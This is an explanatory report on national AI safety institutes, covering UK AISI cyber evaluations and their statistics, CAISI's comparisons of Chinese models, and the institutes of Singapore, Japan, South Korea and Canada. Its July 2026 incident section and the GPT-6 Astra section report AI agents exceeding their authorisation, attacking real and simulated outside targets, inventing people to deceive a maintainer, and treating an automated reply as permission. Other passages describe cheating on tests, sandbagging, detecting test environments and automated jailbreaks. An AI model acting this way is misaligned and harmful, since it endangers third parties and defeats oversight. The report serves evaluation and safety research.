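An Inspect test has three parts. The dataset contains the tasks and, where possible, the correct answers. The solver determines how the model works on the tasks, from answering a single prompt to using tools for hours. The scorer marks the result by comparing it with the correct answer, running a program or having another model grade it. Inspect also logs each run so testers can check how the model reached its answer.

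Because the parts are separate, testers can change the model and keep the tasks, tools and scoring the same. Other institutes can also reuse the code. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used a ready-made agent from Inspect that alternates between reasoning and acting. UK AISI has added tools that isolate agents from other systems, help people analyse long transcripts, and stop repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough.

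Testers also have to decide how long a model may work. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and the best models were still making progress when they reached the limit. When it estimates time horizons, it allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks within that limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

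### What 3 successes in 10 attempts can prove

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. It was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of the ten, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

In May the institute reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though Digital Watch had reported 2 of 10 for the model's first evaluation.

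Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with true success rates from about 7 to 65 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval. A model with a true rate of about 7 per cent would succeed three or more times in only 2.5 per cent of such tests, and one with a true rate of 65 per cent would succeed three times or fewer just as rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from 26 to 88 per cent.

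The two intervals overlap so much that the rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement. Two identical models with a 45 per cent success rate would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete, makes a real improvement more likely. More attempts would narrow the intervals. A 30 per cent score based on 12 successes in 40, for example, would have an interval of 17 to 47 per cent.

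But even a thousand attempts at The Last Ones would be little evidence of how the model would do on another company's network. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's score on the tasks in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the larger class of similar tasks. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so one model can be clearly better than another on a benchmark without being clearly better at that kind of task.

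AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method also separates inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question from differences between the questions it reliably solves and those it reliably fails.

NIST's *New Report* gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of questions, one of word problems about tables and one on formal logic. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their results varied more from one question to another. The reverse was true of the logic questions. Testers could therefore add new table problems and repeat the logic questions more often.

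The method needs more assumptions than a simple average does, as well as enough tasks. In May 2026 UK AISI had only two cyber ranges and did not use them to estimate time horizons. Two examples are too few to learn much about corporate networks in general, whatever the statistical method.

### When models cheat

A correct answer doesn't always show the skill that testers meant to measure. A model can cheat by using an unintended shortcut, such as finding a published solution, and an automatic scorer would record that as a success. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

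Testers therefore have to read the transcripts, or have another model search them for suspicious passages. They then have to decide how to score the runs in which the model used a shortcut. Counting these as successes would overstate the model's hacking ability, but counting them as failures might understate it, since the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. The fairest solution is to close the shortcut and run the test again, if the institute still has access to the model.

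### What the results support

From the April results, UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would defeat a well-defended system.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a model's success on a test establishes a minimum level of ability. A failure is harder to interpret. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

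The institute then spent five months building a harder range called "Zero Energy" and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy represents a research company whose network is divided into several parts, with software that watches each machine for attacks. Its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December the institute announced that two models had solved it.

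| Model | Test | Completed runs that succeeded | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April version) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (May version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview (May version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 (May report) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
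| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. This time the difference between generations is far too large to be due to chance.

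It is less clear what kind of attack the models carried out. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave both models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it did not give them login credentials. The test therefore resembled an attack by someone already inside the network. The confidence intervals in the table don't account for such errors.

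Zero Energy differed from a real company in other ways. It had no security team to respond to an attack, it used no cloud services, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as warning that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But a larger budget, better tools or a human helper might have made the models more effective.

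UK AISI will soon need harder tests again. No model could complete any expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them. It also solved the six longest tasks in the time-horizon set on every attempt, even with the low token limit.

Long tests are also hard to fit into a short period of access. At GPT-6 Astra's median time, 12 runs of Zero Energy one after another would take three weeks. An institute can run them at the same time on more computers, but it still needs time to read the transcripts and repeat any runs spoiled by a setup error. The developer may also change the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

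### Biology and chemistry

Testers can't safely ask a model to make a dangerous pathogen the way they can let it attack a simulated network, so they have to measure parts of the work, starting with knowledge. UK AISI gives models difficult biology and chemistry questions that it has also put to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. These experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By the end of 2025, the institute reported that the best models were far ahead of the experts in biology and catching up in chemistry.

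Few biologists know every branch of the subject, so the experts' low scores don't mean they were incompetent. A model can beat this baseline by knowing a little about many fields, but that is less useful in a laboratory than knowing why one experiment keeps failing. The institute therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and find the fault in an experiment.

DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that models are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. To measure that help, an institute has to study people as well as models. The clearest design would give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary sources, then compare their work on a harmless task. Running such a trial takes much longer than asking a model a set of questions, so a new model may well be released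 before the results are ready.

In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which are specialised AI systems for biology. The safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute found that this removed harmful abilities without doing much damage to other abilities. But the protection might not survive if someone downloads the model and trains it further.

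### How long safeguards hold

To test the safeguards of a general-purpose model, UK AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets around the safety rules for many different requests, and record how long it takes to find one. DSIT reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

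The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on who is attacking. UK AISI's specialists are more skilled than most criminals and sometimes have inside information from the developer, so an amateur would probably need longer. Automation could shorten the search. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A safeguard that holds off a human expert for seven hours may protect much less against a program that can try variations without a break.

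### The American assessments of Chinese models

CAISI's public assessments mainly compare Chinese models with American ones. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Because the model is open-weight, the institute could run it on rented computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of the company's own results to check that it had set up the model correctly.

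| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs into other languages) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50 per cent chance of solving it.

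On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it was level with American models only two months old.

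CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's in two respects. The institute chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it kept PortBench secret, so no developer could have trained a model on the tasks. But nobody outside the institute can check whether those tasks are fair.

But the eight-month figure is less certain than it looks. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, though the DeepSeek model was nearly level with the best American models in mathematics and far behind in cyber. A government worried about hacking needs the cyber result, which CAISI partly estimated from a sample of the tasks. The model's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which accounts for statistical noise but not for the choice of benchmarks.

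The lag that the AI Security Institute found for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also depended on the choice of tests. It was about four months on small cyber tasks and about seven on the longer ranges.

The price comparison in the DeepSeek assessment was more favourable to China. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. In its 2025 assessment, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost, performance and security.

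CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of release, but found its safeguards mixed. According to CAISI, the safeguards let the model help develop cyber attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. However, the model appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

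Those safeguard results apply mainly to people who use GLM-5.2 as its developer supplies it. CAISI tested jailbreaks that rely on prompts alone, and it acknowledges that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can get around the model's safeguards by other means. The capability scores are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model.

### The July 2026 incident

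In July 2026, UK AISI lost control of one of its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which testers used seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The agents had live internet access to download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

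In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people who urged a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

The institute had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from a sealed environment to do this. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but not at all surprised that they attacked real targets in those conditions. UK AISI accepted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

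There were other mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the test. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, through its general monitoring of data leaving the institute's systems. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. With live monitoring of the agents, staff might have stopped the runs three days earlier.

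Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The runs also don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) included unauthorised actions, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The usual confidence interval assumes that runs are independent, which these were not. Help from an earlier agent could also have raised a later one's score on the task itself.

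UK AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution. It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access and separately monitored the models to keep them within the test, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. A setup error in Zero Energy again gave the models too much access, but this time only to simulated systems.

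### Testing what a model does without being told

Most cyber evaluations measure what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. After July, UK AISI also needed to know how often models would attack targets they hadn't been asked to attack. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, in a simulation with no connection to live systems and with the cyber filters off. It published the results on 28 September.

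GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

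The model often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how the testers set up the conversation. A clear refusal might have stopped some of the attacks, or the model might have ignored it, as it sometimes ignored the clearer instructions.

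UK AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have detected signs that its surroundings were simulated. A model in that position might attack more freely than it would in ordinary use because nothing seems real, or behave better than usual because it seems to be under test. Testers therefore don't know whether to adjust the measured rate up or down.

Removing the signs is difficult. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

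A model that recognises a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 UK AISI tried ten detection methods in an exercise where testers had to identify which models were hiding their abilities. Developers have the same problem with their own tests. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but in July part of the realism came from access to the live internet, which the agents used to reach real people.

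## Japan, Singapore and South Korea: guidance, test tools and assurance for companies

UK AISI mostly tests models before other companies have built anything with them. A hospital that later uses one of those models to summarise patients' records adds its own instructions and documents, and perhaps a filter on the answers. The product's summaries may leave out a drug allergy even if the model did well in every government test. The Japanese and Singaporean institutes mainly help companies test their own finished products, through guides and free software in Japan and a wider assurance system in Singapore. South Korea's institute does some of this too, but it runs more tests of its own.

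### Singapore's assurance system

In May 2024, Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. According to the centre's *About Us*, a grant of S$50 million (a little under US$40 million) has funded its work since October 2022. The money comes from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries. The grant also pays for the centre's other research, so the institute itself must cost less than S$50 million.

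Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes IMDA as the Digital Trust Centre's partner in work on AI safety. The centre lists testing, safe design and governance among the institute's first areas of interest. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up in 2023, publish the main testing software and deal with the companies that use it. Most companies' first contact is therefore probably with IMDA or the foundation rather than the institute.

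A company can start with AI Verify, which IMDA introduced in 2022. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes it as a testing framework and toolkit for AI governance. The company runs the software on its own computers, so it does not have to share its model or its customers' data with anyone. The software might compare how often a bank's lending model rejects men and women, or check whether small changes in an application reverse the decision. It cannot measure whether an employee may overrule the model, so on such points the company answers questions and keeps documents as evidence. The company then receives a report that it can show to customers. IMDA sets no pass mark, and a good report does not certify that the product is safe.

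Testing language models required another toolkit, because most requests to them have no single correct answer. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, sends a model or a finished product large sets of test questions and scores the answers. It also lets people attack the product by hand, for instance by trying to make it reveal private data.

Test software is of little use to a company that does not know what to test for, so the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair had to decide which failures would matter in the organisation's product, then how to measure them. In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a continuing programme for trying things out with official guidance.

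The pairs found that ready-made test sets seldom fitted the product, so they had to write many of the cases themselves. Checking the final answer was often not enough, because a product may search documents, choose a passage and call another program before it replies. Testers who looked at those steps could see where an error began. Because people could not read all the answers, testers also used language models to mark them, but they still needed people to check the marking.

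Suppose, for example, that 2 per cent of a product's answers are harmful, and the model that marks them catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will flag 18 harmful ones and 49 harmless ones. The product then appears to fail 6.7 per cent of the time, more than three times the true rate. A tester who knows the marker's error rates can correct the figure, because (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) is 0.02. But somebody has to mark a sample by hand in each language to find those rates, since a model that marks English well may mark Malay poorly.

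Language is a large part of Singapore's work for this reason. In late 2024, IMDA held a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get biased answers out of four language models, in English and in their own languages. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Local testers can recognise an insult or stereotype that a translated English test would miss. In January 2026, the Japanese institute brought private security companies to a later round to learn the techniques, according to Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The Japanese and Singaporean institutes also took part in the international network's tests of models in ten languages.

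The 17 organisations in the pilot volunteered, and companies that expect a bad result are less likely to volunteer. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to test AI products than about how safe the products on sale in Singapore are.

### Japan's guides and test tool

Japan's institute has about 30 staff and is overseen by many government bodies. Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies that take part in the institute, including the defence and farm ministries. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy for the institute, and the institute's director chairs a steering committee that assesses its projects. The secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the institute's July 2026 slides also call the Innovation Platform Agency. IPA answers to the economy ministry and the Digital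 Agency.

The institute has partnership agreements with five public bodies, including IPA and the research institute RIKEN, and some of its staff also hold posts at these bodies. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. In its annual report of March 2026, Japan AISI called itself a "virtual organization" and said that its participants work under different rules on handling information and that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

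Its best-known products are two guides for companies that develop or provide AI systems. One explains what to evaluate, such as harmful output, fairness, privacy and security. The other explains how to plan and carry out attacks on a system and report the results. In March 2025, the institute extended the first guide to systems that handle images and other media as well as text, and added detailed procedures and sample reports to the second after trying the method on a prototype.

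Companies still needed specialist knowledge to turn the guides into test questions, so in September 2025 the institute published an open-source tool with its own test data, which companies can use as it is or adapt to their products. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) states that evaluation should help to prevent both harm to users and society and damage to the reputation of developers and providers. Companies have reason to worry about their reputation even where no law requires a test.

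More than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on robots, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment, which means checking a product or organisation against a standard, often to certify it. The institute's staff also hold posts in the committees that prepare Japan's part in international AI standards. This work could matter more to companies than another guide, because a customer who trusts a certificate does not have to repeat the tests. The institute's other publications cover incidents, data quality and the job of a chief AI officer.

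Japan's government wants companies to use more AI and treats safety partly as a means to that end. Saito (齊藤) in *AISIへの期待* (2026), a Cabinet Office talk to the institute's business partners, cited 2024 surveys in which 55 per cent of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, against 91 per cent in the United States. Among individuals, the shares were 27 and 70 per cent. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, a legal briefing, calls the policy "adoption-first" and describes the institute as a way to build trust through technical checks instead of bans. The danger is that an institute meant to encourage reluctant users may not be eager to publicise a product that fails.

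### Japan's plan for a larger institute

In April 2026 *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the country's institute, concluded that the institute could neither build evaluation tools nor carry out evaluations by itself. NEC and other contractors had built the test tool that the institute published under its own name. A set of test data that it had offered to other countries came from one of its partners, the National Institute of Informatics. Nobody at the institute was checking models for back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control. The Cabinet Office said that the institute had produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money.

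Officials who want a bigger institute have an interest in describing the present one as weak, but the economy ministry (METI) had reached much the same view in January, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Companies can use a good tool whoever wrote it, so hiring a contractor is not a fault in itself. But an institute without experienced testers may not be able to tell whether the contractor's tests are any good.

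The government had already decided to enlarge the institute. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported in December 2025 that a draft national AI plan called for doubling the staff "immediately". On 19 December Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, the size of the British institute. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has lower targets of 60 staff in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

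Some of the new staff will be civil servants on loan. The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to send 13 people for one or two years each. Only three of the posts were for AI security and national security. Five were for work on data quality, a possible certification scheme, and guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, and most of the rest were for administration. The institute was hiring researchers separately. The governing Liberal Democratic Party had urged the government to let the institute pay researchers more than civil servants, because government pay rules make AI specialists hard to recruit, as they do in Britain.

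The institute's funding has grown much faster than its staff. Japan's Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million for it from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion from the one for fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much. At the plan's exchange rate of ¥150 to the dollar, the second sum is $59 million, nearly six times the US institute's yearly appropriation. That is more than ¥280 million for each of the 31 people the Japanese institute had in April, so contractors and partners will presumably spend much of it.

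The largest part of the work is still for companies. The plan includes methods for checking the safety of answers in Japanese, guidelines and a checking tool for AI agents, and research on robots that work alongside people. It also includes preparations for a dedicated facility where the institute could evaluate frontier models before release. A supplementary budget adds to the regular one but does not guarantee the same amount the following year, so the governing party also asked for a steady annual grant.

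The institute's structure has begun to change. In March 2026 it had six teams, none with "evaluation" in its name. The July slides show three teams, including one for evaluation and research.

### South Korea's consortium and its tests of agents

South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* describes a plan for three research divisions, covering policy, evaluation and technology. At the opening in November 2024, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told companies that it was "not a regulatory agency" and would not obstruct their expansion abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that the institute started with eight people from ETRI and planned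 to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. It had probably reached that size by January 2026, when about 30 of its researchers attended a workshop at its offices.

A consortium of 24 companies, universities and other organisations supports the institute, and each member told the institute what it could contribute. In an interview for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), Kim said he expected sharply higher public funding in 2026, which the institute would use to expand its testing and to work more closely with outside groups such as Scale AI, an American company that prepares data and tests for AI developers.

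The institute's research in January 2026, the month the AI Basic Act took effect, went well beyond advice for companies. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026), a report on the workshop, describes tests of agents in isolated environments, automatic generation of test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a software platform for running benchmarks and attacks on a large scale. Researchers also presented work on detecting jailbreaks and deepfakes. Japan's Cabinet Office listed a similar programme among the things its own country's institute could not yet do.

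Part of the institute's work is to inform Korean readers. In March 2026 it published a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report for 2025, a review of the science by experts from many countries. Members of the consortium supplied Korean examples of law and technology for it, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). The institute also issues a quarterly forecast of the debate on AI safety. For the fourth, in May, researchers analysed how words were connected in news reports from February to April, and "governance" ranked first on all three of their measures, according to Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026). Experts then used the results to write scenarios. The method tracks what journalists and officials discuss, which may differ considerably from what models will soon do.

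The Korean institute has recently focused on agents. In Newspim's *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택*, an opinion column of October 2026, the consultant Ha Min-hoe writes that it has worked with Singapore to evaluate how safely agents handle real tasks such as payments and writing. It also built an experimental agent-only social network and used it to test how five Korean and foreign models behaved under attack. The agents did not band together, but there were attempts to extract sensitive information. Ha does not name the models or give the number of attempts, so it is unclear how common such attempts are.

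Such tests suit a country whose companies will buy or build many agents but few frontier models. Ha argues that South Korea follows other countries in frontier models, but that no country yet leads in methods for checking and controlling agents. The column proposes that the government buy only agents that have passed a safety check. Companies would then have a commercial reason to take the tests, as suppliers to the American government do.

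### What companies gain and what governments miss

| | Singapore | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| Size | A share of the centre's S$50 million grant | About 30 staff in March 2026; ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | About 30 staff planned; sharply higher funding expected for 2026 |
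| Help for companies | AI Verify, Project Moonshot and the assurance sandbox, all with IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation | Guides, an open-source test tool and working groups by industry | A consortium, agent tests and a platform for benchmarks and attacks |

A free test tool can reach far more products than government testers could examine, since any company with a computer and some technical staff can run it. It is harder to establish how many companies actually use it. Japan's institute reports that about 100 people attended a public meeting on its tool in February 2026 and that more than 30 organisations are in its working groups. These numbers are modest for an economy of Japan's size, and they measure interest rather than safety. The number of faults that companies found and fixed before customers encountered them would be a better measure, but companies have little reason to publish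 it.

Testing in local languages is the clearest gain. A developer in California may test its safeguards mainly in English, and neither the British nor the American institute has much reason to check how a model answers an elderly patient in Japanese. Japan can also do this work well with 30 people and some good partners, because the partners already have the data and the native speakers.

Companies rarely oppose an institute that works this way because they choose the tests and keep the results. They can also pick easy tests or stop when the results become embarrassing. Singapore's use of outside testers makes this harder, because a specialist can object to a bad test. But the testers cannot publish a failure without the company's agreement, and no regulator is due to receive the report.

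These methods also give a government little warning about the next frontier model. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The Cabinet Office says it covers sharing information on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is going. Access to unreleased models is not on that list, and the memorandum did not get Japan early access to Mythos less than six months later.

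In December 2025 the governing party called for the institute to become a body that the world's AI developers commission to evaluate their frontier models before release. Developers would need a reason to commission it. Britain could offer them skilled attackers and secret knowledge, but a small institute that has mostly written guides has less to offer, and its staff will find it harder to become skilled attackers without access to frontier models. In September 2026 Washington asked American developers to let its own agencies test first, which means an even longer wait for the institute.

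The institute can break out of this circle by practising on open-weight models, which it can test freely. These models lag some months behind closed ones, so the results come too late to influence a release but early enough to help a Japanese bank or power company prepare. South Korea's agent tests are a similar exercise. Both countries can learn to build realistic tests, read the transcripts and notice when a model has cheated without access to unreleased models.

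Access to unreleased models matters little to a hospital or a small manufacturer, which can buy only models already on sale. The Japanese government has concluded that it needs to offer such customers more than advice. Under its roadmap, the institute is to evaluate by fiscal 2028 whether models can help make chemical and biological weapons. The tests the institute designs this year may be too easy by then, as UK AISI's Zero Energy range already is for the best models.

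## Canada, France, India and Australia: institutes that work through other bodies

A government that already funds good AI laboratories can set up an institute without building a new laboratory. It needs a small office to choose subjects, assign funding or work, and tell ministers what the laboratories find. Canada, France and India chose this design. Australia has hired its own testers, but they also depend on other agencies, and a separate body turns their findings into advice for business.

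### Canada's two streams of research

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened on 12 November 2024 with an initial C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is C$10 million a year (just over US$7 million), almost three-quarters of the US institute's funding. It used the abbreviation CAISI seven months before the US institute adopted it. An office in the innovation department oversees the research agenda and deals with institutes abroad.

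More than half the money, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which pays for projects that researchers propose. CIFAR already ran the national AI strategy, as The Logic noted at the time, so it had experience giving grants to AI scientists. The National Research Council, the government's research agency, runs the second stream, which covers subjects the government chooses, such as cybersecurity, and projects with other institutes. The remaining C$23 million funds that stream and the office.

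The two streams answer to different people. A professor with a CIFAR grant can study a danger that no minister has asked about, and can normally publish the result even if it is awkward for the government. The research council can take a question directly from a department without first inviting proposals from universities, and is probably better suited to work that needs confidential government information.

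CIFAR steers the academic stream with three national AI institutes: Mila (Montréal), the Vector Institute (Toronto) and Amii (Edmonton). In February 2025 the programme named nine people to a council alongside its directors, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and the law professor Catherine Régis. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that the nine came from the three institutes, CIFAR, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. They took their first topics from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio of Mila led.

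Under this arrangement experts make the selections, but many of them work at the institutes whose researchers are most likely to apply. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, so it is important that members stay out of decisions about their colleagues and that some members come from elsewhere. CIFAR advertised three places for members at large when the institute opened, according to its *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

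### What Canada paid for and what it learned

The academic stream offers two kinds of grant. Catalyst Grants support risky ideas that could have large benefits, and the first ten, announced in June 2025, covered misinformation, models that follow human values, and safety in real use. Solution Networks fund longer collaborations between researchers. The first two began in November 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. One studies AI-generated content in the justice system, where a judge may have to decide whether a recording of a threat is genuine. The other aims to improve how models work for linguistic minorities, whose dialects they may handle badly.

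By then the National Research Council had started 13 projects of its own, including work on deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for testing models.

The government can use some of this research fairly directly. Courts need guidance on forged evidence, and a department buying a chatbot needs to know whether it handles Newfoundland English as well as Toronto English. But someone has to turn a paper on dialect bias into a test or a purchasing rule before the department can use it to choose a product, and in Canada that job falls largely to the small central office.

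Ministers learn much less from the projects about what the next frontier model will be able to do. When the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to assess models before release. The department's account of the first year mentions joint tests with other countries and an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer, but no test of an unreleased model. Grants are a poor way to get such tests done. A developer that hesitates to give an unreleased model to one government office is unlikely to send it to ten universities, and few academics have the security clearance for tests involving weapons.

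Grants are also slow. The first ten projects came seven months after the institute opened, and Canada announced the first two Solution Networks after a year. At the doubling time UK AISI estimated, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete grew almost sixfold in that year. The delay does little harm to research on dialects, but it could make a study of hacking agents out of date before it begins.

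### Keeping researchers in the country

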